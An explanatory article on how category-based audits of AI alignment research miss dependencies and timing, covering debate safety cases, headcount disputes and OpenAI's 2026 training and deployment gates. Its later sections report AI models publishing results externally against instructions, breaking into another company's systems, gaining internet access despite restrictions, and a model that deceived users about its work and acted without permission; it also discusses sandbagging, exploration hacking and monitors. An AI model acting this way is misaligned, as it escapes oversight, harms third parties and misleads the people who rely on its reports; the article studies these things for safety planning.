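# What category-based audits of alignment research miss about dependencies and timing

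## What is a coverage audit of alignment research?

AI alignment research is technical work on getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than any that exist today. The field has no agreed boundaries. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third yearly survey by the research consultancy Arb Research, covers technical work meant to stop future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects on the world. This includes training models to follow instructions, giving them acceptable values, and restraining their capabilities. It also includes control, in which researchers assume that a model is trying to get around safety measures and look for ways to get useful work out of it anyway.

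A coverage audit checks whether existing research addresses everything it should. The auditor lists what research ought to deal with, lists what researchers are doing, and compares the two.

One reason to audit coverage is to help decide what to fund. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, runs a fund of over £15 million for alignment and control research. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* sets out areas that the institute chose because it thinks the AI safety community underrates them, a judgment that requires some picture of the whole field. In a research agenda of May 2025, the institute's alignment team argued that the most useful project depends on what everyone else is doing, and that the connections between areas are hard to spot. As a result, the team argued, researchers drift towards problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to experiment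 on, and other areas stay neglected even where the whole effort needs them.

The other reason is the stakes. According to the same agenda, no known technical mitigation is reliable past artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across most mental work. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a post presenting one author's self-declared intuitions, is less pessimistic. It says that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

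Auditors can make the comparison in two ways. One is a taxonomy-based audit, in which they sort work into categories or threat models and look for those that nobody is working on. A threat model describes one way an AI system could cause serious harm. For example, a model might recognise that it is in a safety test and hide a dangerous capability, and the developer might then release it.

A plan-anchored audit starts from an end-to-end safety plan or a safety case and looks for steps that still lack support. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, a developer might argue that a coding assistant is safe for internal use because tests show that monitoring software catches its attempts at sabotage.

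### How a category map is made

Category maps group research in different ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international document published in July 2026, has one chapter on assessing risk and another on developing trustworthy systems, and divides the second into specification, design and verification. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts problems both by stage of the risk management process, from planning to mitigation, and by type, separating a lack of scientific consensus from conflicts with established risk frameworks. For *Recommendations for technical AI safety research directions*, the AI company Anthropic asked members of its Alignment Science team to write up problems they thought were important, then grouped the answers. The team says the result is not comprehensive.

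The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety is a good example to follow step by step because Arb Research published its procedure in the review's *Methodology*. The review's unit of analysis is the research agenda, a loose bundle of papers and organisations with similar methods, similar aims, or a common set of leaders and collaborators. Agendas range from tight programmes inside one company to the ordinary post-training work that most AI companies do, which is enormous and has no leader.

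The team gathered papers and posts from December 2024 to the end of November 2025. These included every paper on the preprint server arXiv with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, and all posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field. The team added several people's link collections and a year of ad hoc reading on Twitter. A language model then filtered the links for relevance and made a first attempt at classifying them. It systematically missed some items, so people rechecked and reclassified the filtered list by hand. The reported totals do not quite agree. In one passage, about 700 of more than 2,000 links survive, while other passages give about 800 in the finished review and 3,300 candidates.

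Arb Research drafted the categories from the previous year's list, its own expertise and the first batch of papers. It then split and merged agendas as it worked, ending with around 70. It also tried having an AI system update the taxonomy from the papers, but the results weren't very good. The top-level split for 2025 is between "black-box" work (on a model's behaviour from outside) and "white-box" work (on its internals). In 2024 it was between "control" and "understanding". Theory, evaluations, multi-agent work and a few other areas also have their own main branches. A paper or person can appear in several places.

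Arb Research acknowledges that its reviewers are not specialists in almost any of the areas, spent about two hours on each entry, and mostly caught work that was already in a form suitable for a paper. It did ask ten friends in the field to read the draft and fifty researchers to check the parts closest to their expertise.

The firm also doesn't present the review as an audit. The review's stated purposes are to help people look things up, find their way around and know whom to talk to. A tree built from existing papers is poorly suited to finding gaps, because agendas are included when people work on them. Dead agendas go to a list called the "Graveyard", which is the closest the review comes to showing a category with no current work. To find work that nobody has started, an auditor has to compare the tree with a list drawn up some other way.

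### What each entry records

The entry for "pragmatic interpretability" is typical. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, and the pragmatic kind uses lightweight tools on concrete safety problems where others try to reverse-engineer the whole network. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* has a one-sentence summary, a list of names, three papers and these fields:

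- Theory of change, the route by which the work is supposed to reduce risk. Here, researchers quickly build monitoring tools that help with real problems such as detecting hidden goals.
- General approach, which is "cognitive" for this agenda. Other entries have "engineering" or "behaviorist science".
- Estimated full-time staff, 30 to 60.

Many entries also give a target case, which is how bad a situation the agenda assumes (average, pessimistic or worst-case). Others add funders, critiques, related agendas, and the alignment problems that the work might help with. The staff estimates are rough, such as 5 to 50 people for control and 10 to 100 for monitoring models' written reasoning.

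The spreadsheet version of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety has ten columns (name, section, summary, papers, staff, target case, approaches, problems, funders, names), none of which records prerequisites or dates. The "see also" field links neighbouring agendas but does not show which one depends on the other.

Some of the information missing from the spreadsheet is in the prose of the review's entries. One result depends on another if it cannot be obtained, or cannot be relied on, without it. The entry on Guaranteed-Safe AI, an approach in which a system's outputs come with a quantitative guarantee that they meet a formal specification, mentions such a dependency in a parenthesis: the approach "does require that we solve ontology", roughly the problem of matching an AI system's concepts to human ones. The review has entries for agendas that work on something close to this, including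 natural abstractions, with 1 to 10 staff, and the learning-theoretic agenda, with 3, but the "see also" links for Guaranteed-Safe AI include neither.

Order appears in a similar way. The theory of change for weak-to-strong generalization, which uses weaker models to supervise stronger ones, is a sequence of steps: find techniques that beat current training methods, track whether they fail as models improve, and use the results to keep stronger systems aligned. These steps all belong to one agenda, and none has a date. The entry on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in tests, comes closest to a deadline, since its aim is to detect the behaviour before anyone deploys the model. That aim suggests what this reference calls a gate, a decision, such as starting a training run or releasing a model, that may not go ahead until stated evidence exists. For example, release would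 be a gate if a company required every model to pass a sandbagging test first. Calendar dates appear only in a table of AI companies, which gives their leaders' stated timelines for fully automating AI research. The earliest is mid-2027, but nothing connects these dates to the agendas below the table.

### Agendas against problems

The list that makes the Shallow Review usable as a taxonomy-based audit comes from outside it. In 2023 the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, published a list of core AI safety problems, and Arb Research labelled each agenda with the ones that it might affect. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* shows the count for all thirteen. Seven of them give the range:

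| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals that a model learned in training carry over wrongly to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence can fool its human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack software that supervises it | 13 |
| Corrigibility (accepting shutdown or correction) runs against a goal-directed system's incentives | 6 |
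| Someone else deploys an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| Averting catastrophe may take plans too complex for people to check | 0 |

An agenda can count towards several problems. The thirteen problems have 128 labels in total, and the top three have 79 of them. Someone doing a taxonomy-based audit would conclude from the lower rows that corrigibility gets little attention and that nobody is working on incomprehensibly complex plans.

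The 3 in the second-to-last row partly reflects the scope of the review, which leaves out policy and strategy, where much of the work on competitive pressure would sit. The 0 is also questionable, because debate, which has its own entry, aims to get trustworthy work out of AI systems that people do not trust, and this arguably bears on plans that people cannot check directly. The labels are Arb Research's best guess at what an agenda would affect if it succeeded, so a high count does not measure progress. The people behind the agendas also do not always agree with the labels, though the example here is a single entry from an earlier edition. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, the researcher behind one agent foundations entry rejected the problem label on his own work, changed its target case from worst-case to pessimistic, and replaced a staff estimate of 1 to 10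 with 2.

### Starting from a plan

UK AISI's alignment team works the other way round. It takes a proposal for aligning AI, writes an outline of the safety case that a developer would need, and leaves the holes visible. Then it looks for researchers, often from outside the field, to fill them. Its first worked example is debate, in which developers train an AI system through a debating game whose winning strategy is supposed to be giving honest and accurate answers. To rely on the result, a developer would have to defend four claims:

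1. Training did teach the systems to play the game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers, if the systems play it well enough.
3. The system's behaviour will stay similar in deployment.
4. Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

Each claim leads to open problems. The first fails if a model engages in exploration hacking, which means avoiding certain behaviours during training so that training cannot reinforce them. The second faces the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument that an honest debater would need exponentially more time to refute. The fourth is doubtful wherever a single dishonest answer could do serious damage.

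Breaking up the case this way also lets specialists see how much they need to deliver. One subproblem is to find the inputs that would make a model behave badly. Interpretability researchers can work on this without decoding the entire network, while debate researchers assume a solution will exist and continue their own work. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) presented this parallel work as the method's main attraction.

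The standard criticism is that such an audit misses work outside the plan. The criticism is fair, and UK AISI has more or less accepted it. One reader made a version of it in a comment on the agenda. He did not expect debate to pan out, and pointed out that one could equally ask what would make learning from human feedback or model-based reinforcement learning work. He also suggested that the team's list had a "missing bucket" for problems too large to define first and solve afterwards. The team replied that it, too, wanted some of its results to be independent of debate. In an Alignment Forum post about its fund, UK AISI concedes that many of its questions focus on debate and other methods for overseeing capable systems. It promises to bring other areas up to the same level of detail, refers readers to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research for ideas, and says it will fund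 projects outside its own list.

The opposite worry gets less attention and is the subject of this reference. Debate has six papers in the Shallow Review. Asymptotic guarantees, the theory meant to show that a process like debate works given enough resources, has four papers and 5 to 10 staff. An auditor would mark both categories as covered. Yet UK AISI wrote in May 2025 that, in theory, debate should not converge even to approximate honesty because of obfuscated arguments, and that its guarantees depend on somebody solving that problem. A newer version of debate is designed to solve it. If a company plans to use a debate-based safety case to justify releasing a model, it needs the solution before the release, but an auditor would mark both categories as covered even if the solution came a year late.

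## What does a table of categories leave out?

A table that marks debate as covered is accurate, but it has no column for which result a release needs, or by when.

An auditor can keep this information by drawing the plan as a graph, which in mathematics is a set of points (nodes) with lines between them. For a research plan, it works like this:

- Each result that the plan calls for is a node.
- An arrow from X to Y means that Y depends on X.
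- Each node has a duration, which is how long the work takes once it can start, and some nodes also have a deadline.
- Where several arrows lead into the same node, the planner notes whether the node needs all of them or whether any one will do.

The arrows can't form a loop, because then every result in the loop would be waiting for another and nobody could start.

To turn this graph into a category table, the auditor gives each node a label, such as "evaluation" or "interpretability", and counts the nodes under each label. This lets a funder see at a glance that few agendas deal with corrigibility. But the table leaves out the arrows, the durations, the deadlines, and the difference between "all of these" and "any one of these". A reader can't recover them from the table, because many different plans would produce the same one.

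This matters because two plans can produce the same table even if only one will deliver its results in time.

### Seven projects and two finish dates

In this invented example, a company will decide in month 18 whether to release a model, and it has seven projects under way or planned. The last two columns show two different patterns of dependencies between the projects.

| Project | Category | Months of work | Pattern one: needs | Pattern two: needs |
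|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Honesty tests | Evaluation | 6 | nothing | nothing |
| B. Oversight protocol | Oversight | 9 | nothing | nothing |
| C. Training study | Training | 6 | A and B | A |
| D. Interpretability check | Interpretability | 8 | nothing | nothing |
| E. Model audit | Evaluation | 4 | C and D | C and D |
| F. Monitoring | Monitoring | 7 | nothing | nothing |
| G. Safety review | Safety cases | 2 | E and F | B, E and F |

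Someone doing a taxonomy-based audit would find work in all six categories, whichever pattern was true. Both patterns also have 42 months of work in total and the same number of arrows. They differ only in where the arrow from the oversight protocol leads.

In pattern one it leads to the training study, perhaps because the study tests the protocol. The study therefore can't start until month 9, the audit and the review have to wait for the study, and the work ends at month 21, three months after the decision. In pattern two, the training study needs only the honesty tests and can start at month 6. The protocol goes straight to the safety review, which has to wait for the audit anyway. The work ends at month 18, just in time. (Both dates assume that every project has its own staff and starts as soon as it can.)

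No rule can determine from the category table whether the work will be on time. The table is the same for both patterns, so any rule would give the same answer for both, and that answer would be wrong for one of them.

Finer categories don't distinguish the two patterns. If the auditor splits evaluation into honesty tests and model audits, both patterns have seven categories with one project each. Adding the number of staff or the months of work per project doesn't help either, because these are also the same in both. A column of expected finish dates would help, but to fill it in correctly, somebody would have to draw the graph of which projects wait for which.

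The same category table also fits far more than two dependency patterns. If the safety review always comes last and each of the other six projects can depend only on projects earlier in the alphabet, there are 2^15 = 32,768 possible patterns, because the six projects form 15 pairs and each pair either has an arrow or doesn't. Many of these patterns would be silly, and many give the same dates, but the finish date can be anywhere from month 11, if the six projects all run side by side, to month 42, if they run one after another.

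Arb Research doesn't claim to judge timing from a category table, but readers may use the table to make decisions that depend on timing. A funder who sees that oversight already has a project may give the next grant to something else. If pattern one is true, a grant that gets the oversight protocol done in six months instead of nine would bring the whole plan back to month 18. If pattern two is true, the same grant would save no time. The funder can't tell from the table which pattern applies to the company.

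### "All of these" and "any one of these"

A graph also records whether a node needs all its arrows or only one, which can matter as much as the arrows themselves. In pattern one, the model audit needs both the training study and the interpretability check. If either were enough, the audit could start at month 8, when the interpretability check is done, and the review would end at month 14, four months earlier. The honesty tests, the oversight protocol and the training study, which make up half of the 42 months of work, would then be only a backup in case the interpretability check fails, but the category table would stay the same.

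Real research plans have both kinds of condition. In its work on debate, UK AISI relies on guarantees about equilibria, the stable outcomes that the debaters reach if each plays as well as it can. Using these guarantees requires showing that real training reaches an equilibrium and that the model hasn't held back by exploration hacking. The team thinks this will probably take some understanding of the model's internals. One popular route is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the network, though the team is unsure whether it will scale to advanced models. The team names learning theory, the mathematics of when training succeeds, as an alternative, and either would be enough for this purpose.

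Elsewhere, the same agenda lists conditions that must all be met. According to the team, good evidence that a human-level system is aligned requires a theoretical argument for why the method works, data that support the theory, and engineering that makes the method efficient. A protocol with a proof is useless if nobody can run it efficiently. The team makes a similar point about using AI systems to do alignment research. Honesty may be necessary for trusting such a system, but it isn't sufficient, because an honest system can still be wrong.

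A category table doesn't show which lines of work are alternatives and which are needed together. If interpretability fails, the debate plan may still work by relying on learning theory, but theory can't replace the engineering if that fails. How much protection an alternative gives depends on how likely each route is to fail and whether they would fail together.

### How many people work on aligning superintelligence?

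In June 2026, a dispute began over a headcount, which is a category table with one row. Nguyen and peterbarnett (2026) declared in *PSA*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, that almost nobody was working on alignment. They had been talking to someone who assumed that much of the AI safety community was directly trying to work out how to align superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people.

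Their own list of people doing this was short:

- the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory group that works on a research bet by its head, Paul Christiano
- "probably" Sequent, an organisation announced the day before
- parts of Google DeepMind, for work on agent foundations and some of its work on debate
- some scattered people at universities or working independently

The list ended with two question marks. The authors wrote that most other people in AI safety do indirect work such as capability evaluations, risk assessments, control, policy and demonstrations. They added that this was not necessarily a mistake and that neither of them works on alignment.

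One commenter called the post a significant overstatement, though they think ARC is doing some of the most promising work on the conceptual difficulties. They estimated that "probably a few hundred people" do direct alignment work. This includes people researching how to supervise AI systems at tasks that humans struggle to check, how models generalise from their training, mechanistic interpretability, and behavioural red teaming, in which researchers try to provoke bad behaviour.

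The two sides mostly agree about what people are working on, but disagree about which indirect links to the final goal should count. *PSA* describes the route that it leaves out of its count. Many people work on aligning current or next-generation models so that those models can help to align later ones, and hope that this will continue up to superintelligence. Work at the start of this route contributes to the final goal only through several systems that don't exist yet. The count is close to "almost nobody" if it excludes everyone on the route, and most of the field if it includes them all. *PSA* more or less accepted this in a later edit, which says that much and perhaps all of the other safety work ultimately aims at aligned superintelligence, calls the original title "unnecessarily provocative", and adds the word "directly" to the new one.

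Some of the other replies are about whether the route works at all. One reader gave the likely reasoning behind the narrow count but was unsure how much of it to believe. On this reasoning, what works on today's models may tell us little about superintelligent ones, and people who aim to align current systems will gravitate towards methods that only work because the model is weak. If that is right, aligning current models does not help align superintelligence, and it makes sense to leave these people out. Another reader objected to the narrow count, asking why the list included ARC's speculative version of interpretability but nobody who builds on existing interpretability methods.

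Counting more carefully would not resolve this disagreement. The commenter with the higher estimate also gave the indirect route only qualified support, saying there is "a real chance" that other methods will break down during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems rapidly improve AI.

Another reader proposed splitting the field into "alignment" and "meta-alignment", and put Google DeepMind's pragmatic interpretability and much or most of the work at Anthropic, Redwood and Truthful AI in the second group. This is fairer than a single count, but a table with these two categories still doesn't show which later result the indirect work supports or when that result has to exist. Readers need both to judge whether the work will prove useful. One commenter did include such a condition, suggesting that it may be enough to align the earliest superintelligent systems, as long as those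 systems have enough time to develop ways of aligning their successors.

The indirect route is also close to what the AI companies are planning. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that the companies have effectively admitted they will have to hand safety work over to AI once AI systems improve themselves. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, hopes to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust more than themselves to do it well. He considers this much easier than aligning systems smarter than people. In a graph of this plan, much of the current work leads to one node, the trustworthy AI researcher, and the alignment of anything more capable comes after it. The plan fails if companies build superintelligence before they have that AI researcher, even if hundreds of people are working towards it.

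ARC's place in the graph is different. Wiblin, introducing Christiano's lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), describes ARC's work as a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods completely fail. That makes it an "any one will do" arrow. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano thinks that no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. If he is right, the backup is valuable. A count that simply adds ARC's staff to everyone else's leaves out that ARC's work is meant for the case in which the other methods fail.

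Other headcounts have also run into disagreement over whom to include. For the Mint column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. All but xAI, which didn't respond, said the estimates were too low. Anthropic said that safety is part of all its key teams rather than a separate function. Glass.ai also counted people who try to keep chatbots from sending users into psychosis, which is worthwhile work but has little to do with the question in the LessWrong post. Transformer puts the number of full-time researchers thinking seriously about catastrophic AI risks at roughly 100 when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and at six times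 as many by 2025. Each of these numbers may be reasonable for its own definition, but a company couldn't use any of them to find out whether the result it needs for its next release is on the way.

### How cybersecurity added order to a list

Cybersecurity has had a similar problem and solved it by keeping its list of attack techniques and adding their order. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a public list of techniques that attackers use against computer systems. A security team can mark which of these techniques it can detect or block. This exercise is much like a taxonomy-based audit and has the same weakness, since an attack is usually a series of steps in which the early ones make the later ones possible.

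MITRE's answer is Attack Flow, a data format and set of tools for describing sequences of attacker actions. *Attack Flow v3* (2022), from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, explains that defenders typically track one action at a time, which the centre calls a good first step, but attackers usually combine several actions in sequence. The centre's documentation opens with John Lambert's 2015 remark: "Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs." It then describes what defenders can learn from combinations of actions, such as how some techniques set up others and how attackers deal with uncertainty and recover from failure. The centre's *Published Projects* adds that tracking actions one by one makes it hard to build effective defences against attacks with several phases.

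MITRE kept ATT&CK as the list of techniques, and a flow shows the order in which an attack uses them. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Archived Projects*, defenders can also lay a flow over a map of the ATT&CK techniques to understand their coverage. A team that can't detect one technique may still be safe from a given attack if it can reliably stop an earlier step that the attack depends on. A different gap might leave the whole sequence open, but the two gaps look the same on the list alone.

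The comparison with alignment research has limits. Defenders want to break the chain, which may take only one strong defence at the right step, whereas research planners need the chain to hold and can have their plan ruined by a single missing result at a critical step. Defenders can also draw a flow from an attack that has already happened, while planners have to guess how results that don't exist yet will depend on each other. MITRE's reasoning about how attacks work makes Attack Flow sound sensible, but it doesn't show that defenders who use it stop more attacks.

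### Dependencies that are hard to see

An auditor who wanted to add the dependencies between research areas to a table of alignment research would first have to identify them. UK AISI warns that these dependencies are "often hard to spot and not completely understood", and says this is why some areas that the whole effort needs are neglected.

This diagnosis calls for some caution because the team that made it doesn't list the neglected areas and uses the point to introduce its own method, the safety case sketch. Researchers also avoid problems for other reasons, such as a lack of money or good ideas. But the explanation is plausible, and category tables probably make the problem worse. A dependency between two areas belongs to neither of them, so the table has no row for it that could be empty. In the Shallow Review, for instance, the prerequisite for Guaranteed-Safe AI appears only in a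 parenthesis.

The same UK AISI agenda also gives the best argument against putting too much weight on dependencies. The team says most of its open questions are "parallelizable and modular". They don't depend on progress on other questions, and a researcher can understand them without knowing the whole safety case for debate. The team thinks the number of alignment theorists could grow tenfold before anyone needed to find new problems. If most alignment research were like this, the graph would have few arrows between projects, and a category table would leave out much less. In the invented example, with no arrows among the first six projects, the safety review ends at month 11, seven months before the decision.

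However, researchers may be able to work on a question independently even though a developer can't rely on its answer independently. Debate researchers can assume today that somebody else's subproblem is solved, but a developer can't assume that when releasing a model. The safety case depends on the answer to each question, even though the questions don't depend on one another. Working in parallel brings the finish date forward, but the case still can't be finished before the slowest essential answer arrives. If a safety case needs ten answers and nine have arrived, the developer has to wait for the tenth, find another argument, or go ahead without it.

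## Which decisions have to wait for which safety results?

A missing answer delays a developer only when a decision needs it, so an auditor who wants to add order to a category table has to start with a list of decisions. Release is the obvious one. AI companies now say they want safety evidence for four others as well:

- starting a training run, or letting one continue
- running a risky evaluation, such as a test of how well a model can attack computer systems
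- internal use, in which employees work with a model that the company hasn't released
- handing research over to AI systems

These decisions need evidence about a particular model, such as its score on an honesty test. Alignment research supplies the methods for collecting that evidence, such as the test, and the reasons for trusting them. A company can reuse the test on its next model, but it has to collect the evidence again.

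### How OpenAI's gates moved back towards training

OpenAI is a useful case because it published a series of posts about its rules between July and November 2026. The posts build on its *Preparedness Framework*, whose April 2025 version sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. If a model reaches the "High" level, OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before deploying it. It requires safeguards during development only if the model reaches the higher "Critical" level, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still focused on deployment. Its risk process applied to externally deployed models, and to internal ones only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

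OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. They occurred while some employees had limited, monitored access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one case, the model published results on the internet after staff had told it to share them only inside the company. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then restored limited access.

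The evidence for restoring access was fairly modest. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. But OpenAI acknowledges that the model may not misbehave in the same way during a replay. Replaying known failures is also a weak test of how well the safeguards would catch unknown ones. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access.

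The next day, OpenAI announced that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* pointed out that the public had no access to the models in either case. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the risk to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers.

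OpenAI's main response came on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It had paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In RL, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good outcomes. The largest planned RL run stayed on hold while staff used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check the safeguards.

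OpenAI also required monitoring for RL training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It required monitoring of all tool use by the upcoming Astra model, which it thought might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

Under the August rules, many Astra workloads had to wait until engineers could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which makes sense if training has to wait for alignment evidence, because researchers can't collect that evidence until they have somewhere secure to run the tests.

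OpenAI then added a mandatory alignment evaluation after training, which Astra had to go through before OpenAI deployed it more broadly inside the company, as Lehane (2026) explained on September 9 in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Later that month, a model in training gained limited internet access despite OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese technology news report from IT之家.

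OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases. OpenAI treats this as an aspiration because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of AI capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

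The guidelines include a procedure for challenging the documentation, which 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Someone who didn't write the safety case first looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If staff later find a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, they have to activate a plan for pausing every affected run.

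The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that the guidelines cover only RL training, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes the wider process. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. In the research stage, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet rely fully on alignment to prevent harm. During internal deployment, employees can give the model access to the internet, company code and internal messages, so its alignment matters more.

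### Thresholds based on capability

OpenAI's latest proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, would have developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and pass each one only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier.

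The main measure, alongside other evaluations, would be perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. The number depends on the text and on how the model splits it into pieces, so companies would have to agree on both before comparing their models.

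For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The company says models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. It gives no figure for the threshold or for how much monitorability would be enough, so an auditor can identify the result developers need but can't yet say what would count as achieving it.

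A threshold of this kind could also be reached partway through a training run. Developers would then need the monitoring evidence by the time the model's perplexity reached the agreed level, which might be long before the run ended.

### The five decisions and their evidence

Mathur reported on November 30, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, that Anthropic has also raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training its next generation of models. The company is assessing the effects of important new algorithms on safety and monitorability before it uses them in training.

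The table lists what developers say they require for each decision. The third column is an inference about the research behind each requirement.

| Decision | Evidence required first | Research that the evidence depends on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start or continue training | OpenAI: safety documentation before frontier RL continues. Mathur: higher safety and security standards at Anthropic | Predicting large runs from smaller ones; tests that models don't recognise as tests | OpenAI guideline; Anthropic standard |
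| Run a risky evaluation | OpenAI: strong isolation for untrusted code, and monitoring of models that use tools | Containment that holds against the model being tested; fast and reliable monitors | OpenAI rule |
| Allow internal use | Lehane: an alignment evaluation before broader use of Astra. OpenAI: a safety review | Evaluations of long sessions; monitors that follow a whole session | OpenAI rule |
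| Release a model | OpenAI: sufficient safeguards at the High level. OpenAI: another safety review | Tests for deception and for exceeding permission; safeguards against misuse | OpenAI rule |
| Hand over research | Lehane: no fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely | Checking research that people can't easily check; detecting sabotage | General principle |

The evidence for starting a run has to come from earlier models, smaller runs or partly trained versions, because the finished model doesn't exist yet. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends testing its containment with versions saved during frontier training, subject to a safety analysis. Training needs secure containment, and the containment test needs a model from training. A developer can avoid this circular dependency by dividing the run into parts and using a version from one part to test the containment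 for the next. An auditor who draws the whole run as one node would miss this order.

The requirement for handing research over to AI is the vaguest. Lehane wrote that OpenAI aims to build automated researchers that work under human supervision, and called on governments to set shared safety bars for when development should slow or stop. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025) quotes a somewhat more specific requirement that Anthropic had at the time. The company had to write a case that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced those risks to an acceptable level.

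It may also be hard to say when this decision happens. Transformer noted in July that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote over 80% of the company's internal code and that models increasingly shape and monitor their successors. A model with this much influence could quietly corrupt experiments or steer researchers towards dead ends. A company that hands over one task at a time could give a model this much influence without ever reviewing the whole arrangement. To have a gate, the company would need to choose a point in advance, such as the first time people stop checking a certain kind of safety-relevant work.

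### What an audit of release would have missed

Before July 20, 2026, OpenAI needed monitoring of whole sessions for internal use of the long-running model, which was still unreleased. By August 18, it also required monitoring during RL training and evaluations. If an auditor had asked in early 2026 only which results OpenAI needed before releasing a model, whole-session monitoring would probably have been on the list, but with the next release as its deadline.

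When several decisions need the same result, the earliest one sets the deadline. A monitor that is ready just before release is on time for customers, but too late for the employees and outside companies that the model could harm during development.

The audit might also have left out some results. A developer can safely release a model that was trained with RL in an insecure environment, as long as the training itself did no harm. An auditor who worked backwards only from the release decision would therefore have little reason to list containment of training runs, even though OpenAI's August and September pauses were largely about this kind of problem.

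An auditor could have defended the narrower question at the time. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only at the Critical level, and release exposes far more people to a model than internal use does. Earlier evidence is also usually weaker, because the model is unfinished and testers have seen less of its behaviour. That is a reason to check again at release, but a check at release can't prevent harm that happens earlier.

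Earlier gates wouldn't have caught every failure. OpenAI found the problems with its long-running model because employees were using it, so it could not have met a rule that required knowing about every failure before internal use. It could have required a safer trial, with limited access, close monitoring and a way to stop the model, and then used the evidence from that trial to decide whether to widen access.

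### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's release gate blocked a release in at least one case. In late September 2026, the company decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests (quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). It was more deceptive and wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

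The gate worked as intended in this case because the tests existed before the decision, OpenAI ran them in time, and the result changed what OpenAI did. An auditor looking only at release would have asked the right question.

GPT-6.1 Astra also shows why evidence about one model may not apply to the next. The methods for testing deception still worked, but the newer model got worse results. A category table would have "deception evaluations" filled in for both models.

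Still, this was a fairly easy test of whether OpenAI would put safety first. Sam Altman, its chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. OpenAI also had a recent model to sell, because GPT-6 Astra had come out less than a month earlier. The company would face more pressure to release a model that customers loved but that failed a test for some rare, catastrophic behaviour.

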